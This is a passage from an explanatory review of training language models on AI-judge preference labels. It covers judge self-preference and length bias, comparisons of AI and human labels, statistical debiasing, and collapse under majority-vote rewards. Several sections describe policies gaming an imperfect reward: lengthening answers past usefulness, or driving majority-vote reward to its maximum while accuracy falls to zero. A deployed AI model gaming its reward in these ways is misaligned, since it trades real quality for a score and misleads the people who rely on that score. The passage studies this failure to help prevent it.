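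The measured bias was small for most of the larger models: 2.1 points for a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters, 2.6 for one with 32 billion, and 4.8 for a reasoning model built on the 32-billion-parameter model. For a Qwen2.5 model with only half a billion parameters, it was 41.7 points. Chen and colleagues conclude that larger judges are fairer, but the 41.7-point figure may mostly reflect guessing. If the smallest model deserved to win only 8% of comparisons against its rival, Llama-3.1-70B, a judge choosing at random would have given it 50%, and the formula would show 42 points of "self-preference".

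Yang and colleagues guard against this by first checking that a judge can recognise an obvious difference in quality. They give it 100 pairs of answers whose scores from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differ by at least 2.5 points out of 10, and it must choose the better answer in at least 80. They then measure self-preference only on pairs whose scores are within 0.25 points of each other. In one such pair, both answers recommend cleaning a showerhead by tying a bag of vinegar around it. The researchers count how often the judge chooses its own answer in these pairs and subtract a baseline from comparisons that leave out its answers, so that a general preference for a certain style doesn't count as self-preference.

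Across 20 models, stronger ones were not reliably less biased, and some were more biased, which contradicts the advice to simply use a larger judge. The two studies tested different models, and only the newer one screened out incapable judges, so it is probably the better guide for current models. But if GPT-5 and Gemini undervalue something that a third model does well, that model will seem biased in the newer study when it correctly prefers its own answer.

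Yang and colleagues cut self-preference by 31.5% on average by asking judges to compare answers on one quality at a time instead of giving an overall verdict. Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in the same lively style. The bias of Llama-3.1-8B then fell from 18.7 points to 7.2, and that of the 70-billion-parameter version from 3.3 to 1.4, so much of the bias was apparently a preference for a writing style.

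That matters for RLHF, where all the answers in a comparison usually come from one policy. A judge biased towards its own style will score some of those answers higher because they are written more like its own, whereas a bias towards everything from that policy would raise every score equally and cancel out.

### Why 78% agreement isn't always the same

Pairwise agreement measures how often a judge errs, but not whether its errors favor one kind of answer. Suppose people compare 100 pairs of answers of unequal length and prefer the longer answer in 50. Two judges each agree with them on 78 pairs, but the first makes its 22 errors at random, while the second makes all 22 by choosing the longer answer when people preferred the shorter one.

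| | People | Judge with random errors | Judge that errs towards length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people | – | 78% | 78% |
| Longer answer chosen where people preferred it | 50 of 50 | 39 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Longer answer chosen where people preferred the shorter | 0 of 50 | 11 of 50 | 22 of 50 |
| Longer answer chosen overall | 50 | 50 | 72 |
| Reward for being longer | 0 | 0 | 0.94 |

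The last row gives the score gap that best fits each column if the reward model's only input is which answer is longer. For the second judge, the gap is log(72/28), or 0.94 points. People in this example don't care about length, and the first judge's labels reflect that, but a reward model trained on the second judge's labels learns to score longer answers higher.

The first judge's errors also weaken the signal about real quality. If people always choose the more accurate answer, this judge's labels favour it in 78% of pairs, which corresponds to a gap of 1.27 points. That gap is much smaller than people's choices would justify, but it favours the more accurate answer whether that answer is longer or shorter. With the second judge, the more accurate answer always wins if it is longer, but only 56% of the time if it is shorter.

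Collecting more labels helps only with the first judge. If its errors are independent each time it judges a pair, a majority of five verdicts agrees with people about 93% of the time. The second judge repeats its errors, so its agreement stays at 78% however many verdicts are collected. Adding training pairs similarly averages out the first judge's mistakes, but makes the reward model more confident in the second judge's mistakes.

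A developer with some human labels can tell the two judges apart by separating the pairs where people preferred the shorter answer from those where they preferred the longer one. When people preferred the shorter answer, the first judge still agrees with them 78% of the time, and the second only 56%. The same check works for any feature the developer thinks to measure, such as confident wording or lists.

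Position bias is less dangerous for training than its size suggests. Showing each pair in a random order turns most of the bias into random error, because neither answer gains on average. The policy also can't control where its answer appears, but it can control length and style, so it can learn to produce more of whatever the judge overrates.

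## Do people like policies trained on AI rankings as much as those trained on human ones?

The most direct test is to train two policies that differ only in whether people or an AI ranked the answers, then ask people which policy they prefer. In the best-known study of this kind, people liked the two about equally, but its models are now several generations old. A 2025 comparison found human labels clearly better for dialogue, though it used an AI judge rather than people to compare the policies.

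### Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced training on an AI judge's preferences. The researchers, at Anthropic, wanted a chatbot that would refuse harmful requests and explain why, instead of replying evasively. A model already trained to be helpful first answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, criticised its answers according to written principles, and rewrote them. A second model learned to imitate the rewrites. It then produced two answers to each prompt, and an AI judge chose the less harmful one, using one of 16 principles picked at random.

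The reward model learned from 182,831 of these AI comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, so the policy's success can't show that AI labels alone would have been enough.

Crowdworkers judged the constitutional policy less harmful than one trained entirely on human labels. But the constitutional policy began reinforcement learning after imitating the rewrites, while the other started from a model with only general text training. The crowdworkers comparing the policies were also told to prefer an explanation to an evasive reply if both were harmless. The workers who had produced the human harmlessness labels had no such instruction and often rewarded evasiveness, so the human-label policy had learned to meet an older standard than the one used to judge it.

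Bai and colleagues also found that soft labels worked much better than hard ones. When the judge reasoned in writing before choosing, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0% or 100%. Limiting them to between 40% and 60% gave better results.

### A direct comparison

Lee and colleagues, at Google, took pairs of answers that people had already compared and had a large version of the language model PaLM 2 label the same pairs. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, and used each to train a copy of PaLM 2's smallest version, XS. Human raters ranked answers from the two resulting policies and from the starting policy, before reinforcement learning.

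| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels preferred to starting policy | 71% | 63% |
| Human labels preferred to starting policy | 73% | 64% |
| AI labels preferred to human labels | 50% | 52% |

None of the differences between AI and human labels in this table is statistically significant. For a third task, harmless dialogue, raters judged each answer separately because many answers were equally safe. They rated 88% of answers harmless from the policy trained on AI labels, 76% from the one trained on human labels and 64% from the starting policy. The AI-label policy's lead is statistically significant.

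The harmlessness result doesn't necessarily mean the AI judge was better than people at recognising harm. The reward model trained on human labels predicted people's choices on new pairs slightly better than the one trained on AI labels (72.1% against 69.7%), yet raters found the policy trained with the human-label model more harmful. The people who labelled the dataset probably had a somewhat different idea of harm from the people who rated the policies.

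Policies that are equally popular can also have different faults. Lee and colleagues read through the summaries and noticed that the human-label policy sometimes invented plausible details, such as the age of a post's author, while the AI-label policy sometimes wrote run-on sentences. However, when raters scored 70 examples for accuracy, coverage and coherence, there was no significant difference between the two policies.

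The judge's task was easier than it would be in many RLHF projects. The two summaries in a pair often came from different policies, so they probably differed more than two samples from one policy would. The judge's agreement with people on summaries, 78.0%, also covers only pairs on which the human labeller had been highly confident. Lee and colleagues compare it with the 73 to 77% from Stiennon and colleagues, but people agreed with one another on about 80% of the easiest pairs. (This filter applied only to the measurement of agreement. The reward models trained on all the pairs.)

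### Why did a poor judge train a good policy?

Smaller versions of PaLM 2 agreed with people less often. They were also more likely to choose the same position, first or second, when the researchers swapped the order of the two summaries.

| Version of PaLM 2 | Agreement with people | Same position chosen in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| L | 78.0% | 18% |
| S | 73.8% | 21% |
| XS | 62.7% | 56% |

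Lee and colleagues then used XS as the judge for summaries, so that the judge was no larger than the policy. People preferred the resulting policy to the starting one 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the policy trained with the large judge. The small judge's rankings differed from people's on 37% of even the clearest pairs, yet this seems to have lowered the preference rate by only three points.

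One possible explanation is that its errors were mostly random and averaged out. Random errors narrow a reward gap without reversing it. Where people always prefer the same answer, the gap shrinks from 1.27 points at 78% agreement to 0.52 at 62.7%. The policy that best balances the reward against the KL penalty is

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

so a reward gap of g multiplies the odds of the better answer by exp(g/β). In this notation, the penalty that Lee and colleagues used corresponds to a β of about 0.053. Even a gap of 0.52 would then multiply the odds by about 19,000. Real training stops well before that point, but with such a weak penalty a smaller gap needn't make much difference.

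The position bias suggests that many of the errors were of this harmless kind. XS chose the same position in both orders for 56% of pairs, almost always the second. Averaging the two orders gives these pairs a soft label between 0.25 and 0.75, so none can produce a strong preference. If the averaged labels for these pairs were no better than guesses, XS must have agreed with people on about 79% of the other pairs, since 0.56 × 0.50 + 0.44 × 0.79 = 0.63. A judge with this pattern of errors does much less damage than one that is consistently wrong on 37% of pairs.

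The reward model trained on XS's labels also matched people's choices on new pairs 66.4% of the time, more often than the labels themselves did. We would expect this if random errors had cancelled out. The new pairs probably also included unclear cases, which would make the improvement larger than it looks.

Averaging is a less convincing explanation for stronger judges. When Lee and colleagues sampled the large judge's verdict on each pair repeatedly and averaged the results, averaging 16 samples matched human judgements no more often than averaging four, so the judge's remaining errors were mostly consistent. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes AI feedback in general as low in noise but high in bias, and human feedback as the reverse. *ABC-Align* (2026) also treats the errors in AI labels as systematic.

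Length accounts for part of the small judge's success. The policy trained with the large judge produced summaries averaging 164 characters, compared with 161 for the human-label policy and 132 for the starting policy. Lee and colleagues estimated how often each policy would have won if its summaries had been the same length as the starting policy's.

| Labels used for summaries | Preferred to starting policy | After adjusting for length |
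|---|---|---|
| Human | 73% | 61% |
| Large AI judge | 71% | 59% |
| XS judge | 68% | 59% |

The XS-trained policy loses about half of its advantage, and it no longer trails the policy trained with the large judge. Much of the raters' preference may have been for slightly more detail, which even a poor judge can learn to reward.

The test may also have been too coarse to detect the harm done by a poor judge. In another experiment, two prompts for the large judge produced labels that agreed with people 76.1% and 78.0% of the time. The resulting policies beat the starting policy 63% and 67% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the better policy should beat the other in about 54% of direct comparisons, but it won 59%. Lee and colleagues report no direct comparison between the policies trained with the XS and large judges, so the real difference could be larger than three points. It could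 also be zero, since the large judge's default prompt produced a 71% win rate in the main test and 67% in this one.

The two-prompt experiment also shows that the reward model's accuracy can be a misleading measure of label quality. The prompt that led to the better policy had the less accurate reward model, at 74.2% against 77.9%.

*Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) also supports using weaker judges. It reports that a much more capable model doesn't necessarily give much better feedback. However, its weak judge was first trained on labelled preferences, unlike PaLM 2 XS.

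### Scoring answers without a reward model

Training worked better still when the small judge scored each summary directly, with no reward model in between. People preferred the resulting policy to the starting one 74% of the time, and to the policy trained on the same judge's rankings 60% of the time, or 56% after adjusting for length. Lee and colleagues suggest that direct scoring works better because it avoids staleness and keeps information from the judge that a reward model loses.

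*Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) gives another reason to consider direct scoring. Scores from Llama 3.1 405B matched people's choices for 79% of summary pairs, 74% of helpfulness pairs and 82% of harmlessness pairs. When the same model compared two answers instead, the figures were 73%, 68% and 60%. Some of this difference may come from how agreement was calculated. The researchers measured agreement with the answers in each order and averaged the results, so a pair counted as half right if the judge chose the same position both times. Averaging the judge's probabilities across the two orders first might have recovered a correct preference from some of those pairs.

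### Were the policies just learning from a stronger model?

A large judge may have knowledge that the policy lacks, in which case the gains could come from that knowledge rather than from the rankings themselves. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) tested this in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*. They noticed that many RLAIF projects first trained a policy to imitate answers from the weaker GPT-3.5 and then had GPT-4 judge the policy's answers. They compared this approach with simply training the policy to imitate GPT-4's answers.

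The tests covered several families of models, including Llama and Mistral. For most of the models, adding GPT-4's feedback after training them to imitate GPT-3.5 raised scores substantially, often by more than 10 percentage points. But imitating GPT-4 alone did as well or better for every model. Feedback from GPT-4 added little or nothing when the policy had already imitated some of GPT-4's answers.

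A small simulation shows why imitating a teacher can work better than learning from rankings. The policy could give 100 answers, ordered by quality. The teacher's answers were typically around the 80th percentile and the policy's own around the 40th. The policy improved when it learned from perfectly accurate rankings of its own answers, but it still did worse than one that copied the teacher, because the sampled pairs contained hardly any excellent answers to reinforce.

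This is a good argument against collecting rankings when a stronger model's answers are available to copy. Developers of the strongest available model have no such answers. The argument is also less relevant to whether AI rankings can replace human ones, because Sharma and colleagues didn't train any policy on human rankings. They warn against extending their result to RLHF, since people often find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write one.

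Their evaluation may also have favoured imitation, because GPT-4 judged the finished policies and AI judges can favour answers written in their own style. But GPT-4 had also provided the feedback for the RLAIF policies, using the same instructions, which should have helped those policies.

Lee and colleagues show that a policy can improve without a stronger model as its judge. In their direct-scoring test on helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting policy were the same model, and people preferred the trained policy to the starting one 66% of the time. The judge had no information that the policy lacked, so the improvement must have come from training the model to produce answers it could already recognise as good.

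### How far did the training go?

Lee and colleagues trained for eight passes over their prompts. For summaries, sampling one answer per post in each pass would give over 900,000 answers, so the runs weren't especially short. But they did only one round of ranking, so the AI judge never ranked the trained policy's answers for further training.

The researchers also chose when to stop training each policy, picking from four versions that had earned high rewards at different points. An AI judge compared each version's answers with the starting policy's, and the researchers read about a dozen examples before choosing one. This would have screened out versions that had visibly deteriorated. The near-tie between AI and human labels therefore applies to policies stopped at a good point, and it might not hold if they were trained much longer.

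After too much training, some of Bai and colleagues' policies became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to harmful prompts.

### Later comparisons and mixed labels

In *RLTHF* (2025), Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, compared AI, human and mixed labels on two of the same data sources, Anthropic's dialogues and Reddit summaries. They used GPT-4o for the AI labels, trained policies with Direct Preference Optimization, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare the trained policies' answers with those of the starting policy.

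| Labels | Preferred to starting policy, dialogue | Preferred to starting policy, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| AI, plus human labels for random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| AI, plus human labels for pairs likely to be wrong | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

For summaries, policies trained on AI labels scored within a point of those trained on human labels, much as in the earlier study. For dialogue, training on AI labels produced no improvement, while training on human labels did. The evaluator was an AI judge, so these results can't show which policy people would prefer. But if AI judges tend to prefer the same outputs, the evaluator should have favoured the policy trained on AI labels, which makes the advantage for human labels more convincing.

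The best policies used human labels for only 6 to 7% of the pairs, chosen because the AI judge had probably mislabelled them. Xu and colleagues think this mixture beat all-human labels because human datasets contain noise. Their method trains a reward model on a cleaned subset, then uses it to relabel the whole dataset. The all-human policy apparently learned from the original labels, so some of the difference could come from relabelling rather than the mixture.

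The labels in this study may also have been unusually easy to predict. The final reward models matched 91.8% of held-out labels for dialogue and 89.6% for summaries. In the study by Lee and colleagues, reward models trained on human labels matched 72 to 76% for dialogue and 79% for summaries. Correcting 6% of the labels might achieve less if the labels were noisier.

Simply pooling human and AI labels has been less successful. Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on both kinds of label for summaries. People preferred the resulting policy to the starting one 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone. The difference wasn't significant, but adding AI labels showed no benefit.

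### Can a few human labels correct many AI ones?

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* why pooling AI and human labels doesn't generally remove an AI judge's bias. In the earlier example, the judge chose the longer answer in 72% of pairs, while people did so in 50%. If a developer pools 9,000 of the judge's labels with 1,000 human ones, the longer answer is still chosen in 69.8% of pairs, and the reward for being longer falls only from 0.94 to 0.84.

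Their correction has the AI judge label the human-labelled pairs as well. The training loss becomes

corrected loss = L(AI pairs, AI labels) − [L(human pairs, AI labels) − L(human pairs, human labels)]

where each L is an average loss. The part in brackets estimates how far the judge's labels distort the loss, and subtracting it removes the distortion on average. In the example, the same calculation gives 72% − (72% − 50%), or 50%, which is what people actually chose. If the human-labelled answers came from a different model, the method also gives more weight to those that resemble the AI-labelled ones.

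The size of the human sample limits how precise the correction can be. In this example, the estimate of how often people choose the longer answer has a standard error of 1.58 percentage points with the 1,000 human labels alone. Adding the 9,000 AI labels and correcting them reduces this to 1.39 points, about as much as adding 290 human labels would. Even an unlimited number of AI labels would help less than adding 460 human ones, because the estimate of the judge's bias would still depend on the original 1,000 human labels.

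A judge that agrees with people more often makes the AI labels more valuable. Under certain technical conditions, Xia and colleagues prove that the trained policy's shortfall from the best possible one is at most proportional to

√(v/N) + √(v · ν/n)

plus a term for errors in the weighting. Here N is the number of AI labels, n is the number of human labels, v measures how complex the policy is, and ν is the rate at which the judge and people disagree. More AI labels reduce only the first part. The second falls only with more human labels or a better judge.

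Xia and colleagues deliberately biased the AI judges in their experiments, for example towards longer summaries. The corrected methods did better than simple mixtures and nearly as well as training on all the clean labels. But in the summary and dialogue tests, the "human" labels came from another language model, Claude Haiku 5.5. Those tests show that the correction can recover one model's preferences from another's biased labels, which may be easier than recovering people's preferences.

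The approach has also worked for image generators. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports results competitive with training on human labels alone, while using far fewer human labels. The correction helped most when the AI labels were furthest from human preferences.

### What do developers use now?

Liu and colleagues note in their 2026 survey that many systems still use some human supervision to maintain quality. The amount of supervision varies, and it doesn't always involve new rankings.

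*Skywork-Reward-V2* used human labels to guide its AI judges. For each new pair, it found similar pairs that people had already labelled and put them in the judges' prompt as examples. Several language models then voted on the new pair. After each round, it checked progress on a separate set of human-labelled pairs.

*RightDiff* (2026), a project from November on training models to act as judges, used existing labels to filter a model's judgements. The researchers had a large Qwen3.5 model describe the differences between two answers, write criteria for judging them, and choose the better one. They discarded its work whenever its choice contradicted the existing label. Humans had checked one of their sources, a general collection of 80,000 preferences. Another source needed no rater, because each pair consisted of a correct program and a copy with a deliberately added bug.

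## How can a ranking error strengthen itself during training?

Lee and colleagues ranked answers only once. If developers also rank the trained policy's new answers, training has already made a wrong answer that won the first ranking more common, so agreement-based ranking is more likely to choose it again. The size of this effect depends on which model the KL penalty uses as its reference and on how many prompts are in the training set.

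### A single wrong answer

Suppose a policy gives the same wrong answer to a maths question in 40% of samples, the right answer in 30%, and a different answer each time in the other 30%. With enough samples, the wrong answer wins the majority vote and only it earns a reward.

Let p₀ be that answer's share under the reference model and p its share under the policy. All the other answers earn the same reward, so training has no reason to change their proportions to each other, and the objective of standard RLHF reduces to

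p − β · [p · log(p/p₀) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))]

The first p is the average reward and the rest is the KL penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives

log(p/(1 − p)) = log(p₀/(1 − p₀)) + 1/β

The reward gap g is 1 here, so the earlier factor of exp(g/β) becomes e^(1/β). The best policy multiplies the odds of the majority answer by this factor, whether or not that answer is correct. He and colleagues also derive this factor.

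With a β of 1, the factor is about 2.72. The wrong answer's odds rise from 0.67 (0.4/0.6) to 1.81, so its share rises from 40% to 64%. If the reference is still the original model, the share stays at 64% however many more votes the developers hold. If they instead make the newly trained policy the reference for the next round, and train to the optimum each time, the odds rise by the same factor every round.

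| Round | Wrong answer, original reference | Wrong answer, updated reference | Right answer, updated reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 40% | 30% |
| 1 | 64% | 64% | 18% |
| 2 | 64% | 83% | 8% |
| 3 | 64% | 93% | 3% |
| 4 | 64% | 97% | 1% |

Keeping the original reference helps only if β is large enough. With a β of 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, and a single round takes the wrong answer from 40% to 99.99%. β would have to be above about 2.5 to keep the wrong answer below half. The same penalty would also hold back a right answer that started at 40%, so limiting the damage from bad votes also limits the benefit of good ones.

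### When does the share reach 100%?

He and colleagues prove that repeated majority voting can drive the policy all the way to the answer that won the first vote. Their theorem has two assumptions:

- the same answer wins the vote in every round;
- every update raises that answer's share.

The winning answer's share then converges to 100%. Solutions that end in that answer keep their original proportions to each other.

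The second assumption isn't strong enough as stated, because a share could rise in ever smaller steps and stall at, say, 70%. The proof uses a stronger version, in which every update covers at least some minimum fraction of the distance to that round's optimum. The theorem also shows that once the other answers are rare, their combined share is multiplied by e^(−1/β) each round, or 0.37 when β is 1. That rate is exact only if every update reaches its optimum. If each update covers a tenth of the distance, the factor is about 0.94, so the other answers still disappear eventually, but their share takes about eleven rounds to halve.

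This theorem uses the current policy as the reference in every round, so it doesn't cover training with a strong penalty for moving away from the original model, where the share levels off early. It better describes training with little or no such penalty. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) points out that PPO has an implicit penalty for moving away from a recent version of the policy. That penalty slows each step but doesn't limit the total change over many steps.

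To check the assumptions, He and colleagues trained a model on four maths problems, one at a time, with 1,024 samples per vote. The most common answer to each problem started with 7 to 15% of the samples. Its share rose at each of the first ten steps and was above 98% after 50, and it remained the most common throughout. For one problem, the share was 7% at the start, 18% at step 10, 80% at step 20 and 99% at step 50.

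Votes in real training usually involve far fewer samples, so the first assumption is less safe. In the 40% example, the right answer beats the leading wrong one in about 29% of eight-sample votes and ties with it in another 16%. A few lucky votes early on could put the right answer ahead for good. If the right answer starts with only a narrow lead, a few unlucky votes could put it behind for good.

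### What happens if the ranking is made only once?

The policy's later answers can't change a one-off ranking, so the error doesn't feed itself, but the policy can still exploit it.

Yang and Kasneci rank their answers once and keep the original model as the reference. For the question about European summers, the policy might give the misconception in 75% of samples and the correct explanation in the rest. If the reward model scores the misconception one point higher, their β of 0.5 allows the odds to rise by a factor of e², from 3:1 to 22:1. The misconception's share then rises from 75% to 96% and stays at that level.

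The error would start to strengthen itself if they sampled new answers from the trained policy, ranked those by similarity and fitted another reward model, because the correct explanation would now be an even rarer outlier. Making the trained policy the new reference would also remove the limit at 96%. By this point, switching to a better ranker might not help much, because about 84% of samples of four answers would contain no correct explanation for it to rank first.

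Even a ranking made only once can severely damage a policy that trains on it for long enough. In a deliberately extreme experiment, He and colleagues sampled eight answers to each of 1,024 prompts, took one majority vote per prompt, and used the resulting rewards unchanged for 1,024 updates. The policy eventually earned the full majority-vote reward, but its accuracy on three mathematics tests fell to zero.

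### Over-optimising a fixed reward model

This kind of failure also affects reward models trained on good labels. Gao and colleagues measured it using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers, then trained a policy against one of the smaller models and tracked the policy's gold score. At first, the policy's scores from both models rose. Later, its score from the smaller model kept rising while its gold score fell.

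For reinforcement learning, this formula fitted the gold score R well:

R = d · (a − b · log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and a and b are constants for a given reward model. The score peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level at e times that distance. For example, if the best policy is at a KL divergence of 10, the formula implies that quality returns to its starting level at about 74. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so their policies could move further before the score fell. More data helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

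Gao and colleagues explain the fall with an example in which longer answers are always better in the training data. The reward model learns to reward length, and the policy writes longer and longer answers, eventually passing the point where extra length helps. Under simple assumptions about its distribution, random noise in the scores would have a milder effect, making the true gain smaller than the measured one but never reversing it.

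In these experiments, the KL penalty didn't change the gold score at a given distance from the initial policy, so it acted like stopping early. The researchers caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings. Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits policies trained directly on preference pairs, with GPT-4 as the evaluator. Correcting for length didn't fix the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

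How far a policy can safely move also depends on the number of comparisons behind the reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. Developers should therefore let K grow in line with log M. If it grows more slowly, they miss some of the improvement the data could support, and if it grows faster, they risk over-optimisation.

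This formula suggests that adding more labels is a limited way to make up for weak ones. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the achievable gain by only 41%. In these experiments, the gold model also supplied the labels, so the gain is an improvement by the labeller's own standard. A million comparisons labelled by a similarity ranker would make the reward model better at predicting similarity, but no more likely to prefer the correct explanation of summer.

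### What changes when the ranking is repeated?

Repeating the ranking is supposed to reduce over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, with fresh labels for each, adds b · d · log k to the gold score. At the distance where a single round would peak, four rounds would give about 2.4 times the gain. They didn't test this, and the calculation assumes that a and b stay the same from round to round and that the fresh labels come from the gold standard. People who rank a new batch can notice that the answers have become too long and mark them down. A similarity ranker can't do this, because it favours answers that resemble each other, and when every answer is too long, the overlong answers do.

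In the 40% example, repeating the vote made no difference as long as the original model remained the reference. The reward was 1 or 0 in every round, and the wrong answer's share stayed at 64%. Other agreement-based rewards can keep strengthening an error even when the original model remains the reference. EMPO, for example, rewards an answer by the share of samples that have the same meaning as it, so the reward rises as the answer becomes more common.

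Suppose that a question has only two plausible answers, that the model initially gives the wrong one 60% of the time, and that β is 0.4. The first rewards are 0.6 for the wrong answer and 0.4 for the right one. If the developers never recalculate them, the best policy gives the wrong answer 71% of the time. If they do, the rewards become 0.71 and 0.29, which raises the wrong answer's share to 81%. Further rounds raise it until the KL penalty stops it at about 93%.

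A live reward based on agreement works like repeated ranking with very short rounds, so no one has time to inspect a batch between rounds.

Researchers had already found this loop in pseudo-labelling, which trains a classifier on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. The network predicts labels for the unlabelled examples, then trains on its own predictions. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) uses the term "confirmation bias" for overfitting to incorrect predictions. According to the paper, hard labels encourage overconfidence, while soft labels reduce the bias, as does including a minimum number of correctly labelled examples in every training batch.

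Majority-vote training has neither of these protections, because its rewards are all-or-nothing and no true answers are mixed in. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) adds that the bias is worse when true labels are scarce, and that most of the overfitting may happen early, when more of the network's labels are wrong. If most of the overfitting in majority-vote training also happens early, checking the labels would help most then.

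### Can an error spread from one prompt to another?

Some policies collapse much further than they should if each prompt were separate, as assumed so far. Under that assumption, a policy should become more confident in whatever answer it already preferred for each question, right or wrong. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) instead gives the example of a policy that answers "0" to every maths problem, whose answer would win every vote. The size of the training set also seems to matter. He and colleagues found that training was stable with 128 problems or fewer but ended in collapse with 512 or more.

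*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) offers an explanation. Problems share the model's parameters, so a change that helps one answer win can affect the answers to every other problem. Ding starts with a single problem that has two answers, + and −. The policy gives + with probability p. Training draws three samples and rewards those that give the majority answer.

A rewarded + raises the log-odds of + in proportion to 1 − p, and a rewarded − lowers them in proportion to p. A + sample is in the majority unless both of the others are −, so it earns the reward with probability 1 − (1 − p)². For a − sample, the probability is 1 − p². The average push on the log-odds is therefore

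p(1 − p) · [(1 − (1 − p)²) − (1 − p²)] = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The push is zero at 50% and otherwise favours the answer that is already ahead. It grows from 0.048 at 60% to a maximum of 0.096 at 79%, then falls to 0.010 at 99%, because a nearly certain policy can change little further.

Now suppose the policy answers + to one problem 60% of the time and to another 40% of the time. Their pushes are +0.048 and −0.048, so a parameter that affects both problems equally doesn't move. If sampling noise then nudges both towards +, to 62% and 42%, the pushes become +0.057 and −0.039. They no longer cancel, and the shared parameter moves further towards +.

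If the policy had been more confident, with shares of 90% and 10%, a similar nudge would have corrected itself. At 91% and 11%, the pushes are +0.067 and −0.076, so their sum moves the shared parameter back. A shared bias grows while the policy's probabilities are between 21% and 79%, and shrinks outside that range. Ding shows that the single-problem push is strongest at the boundaries of this range.

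In a language model, the shared parameter could be anything that moves all answers the same way, such as a preference for a certain format, short answers or a particular number.

### Why would more problems make this worse?

A shared bias can grow only for a limited time, because the model is also becoming more confident in its answer to each problem. Once most problems have left the uncertain range, the bias starts to fade. The outcome depends on whether the bias grows faster than the model's confidence.

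In Ding's model, the log-odds for problem i are

z_i = u_i + λv

where u_i is a parameter for that problem alone, v is the shared parameter and λ is the strength of the sharing. With N problems, each u_i gets only 1/N of the training, so a larger training set makes every problem slower to settle. The shared parameter learns from all the problems, so its bias grows at a rate that doesn't depend on N. More problems therefore give the bias more time. The critical number of problems is approximately

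N_c = log(1/δ) / (λ² · log[F*/F(a)])

where

- δ is the size of the initial shared bias, which comes from sampling noise;
- a is how far the log-odds are from zero at the start;
- F(a) is the push at that point, and F* is the maximum push, 0.096.

For example, with a λ of 0.1 and a policy that gives its preferred answer to each problem 62% of the time, the push is 0.058, so the logarithm in the denominator is log(0.096/0.058), or about 0.51. In the simulations, the noise corresponded to a numerator of about 2.6, which makes the critical number 2.6/(0.01 × 0.51), or roughly 510 problems. Above that, the shared bias grows large enough to overturn the answers on the other side.

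Ding tested the formula in simulations with real sampling and voting. The initial majority was correct for 80% of the problems, and half of the problems favoured each answer. Below the critical number, the policy became more confident and its accuracy stayed near 80%. Above it, the policy ended up giving the same answer to every problem. The majority-vote reward then reached almost 1, and accuracy fell to 50%.

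For the example above, the simulated threshold was 536 problems. Other settings moved it a long way:

- Reducing λ from 0.28 to 0.035 raised the threshold from 60 problems to 5,750.
- Raising the policy's initial share for its preferred answers from 54% to 75% raised the threshold from 189 problems to 8,740.
- Policies that started at 80% or above never changed a single answer, even with over 16,000 problems.
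- Increasing the batch size from 8 to 128 only about doubled the threshold.

Even a mostly confident policy could collapse. When 30% of the problems started out uncertain and the rest were settled, it took about 14,700 problems for the policy to collapse. Larger votes helped a little. With GRPO, increasing the samples per vote from 3 to 16 raised the threshold for collapse from 548 problems to 1,557.

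Sharing can also protect against collapse. If training on one problem makes the policy more confident in its existing answers to the others, all the problems leave the uncertain range sooner. In simulations where this effect was strong enough, no run collapsed with up to 32,768 problems. However, the effect also makes the policy more confident in its existing mistakes.

### Does the theory work in a real network?

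Ding also trained small Transformers, the type of network that language models use. Each network received six digits and had to decide whether the first three had a larger sum than the last three. Brief training on true labels brought accuracy to between 82% and 92%. Majority-vote training then continued without labels.

The best evidence for the theory comes from a change to the network's design. One version processed each input twice, the second time with the two halves swapped, and used the difference between the two results, so anything that pushed all the answers in the same direction cancelled out. None of this version's 168 runs collapsed. When Ding added back a strong enough shared bias parameter, 335 of 336 runs collapsed.

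Ordinary networks behaved much as the theory suggests. One never collapsed in six runs with 16 problems, but always did with 512 or more. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the policy less certain, increased the number of collapses from 29 to 37 out of 42 runs.

Predicting which runs would collapse was much less successful. Ding measured the strength of the sharing in each network before majority-vote training and put it into the simulation. The simulation then predicted whether most runs would collapse for each combination of network, settings and number of problems. It was right in 71% of 154 cases, whereas always predicting collapse would have been right in 73%.

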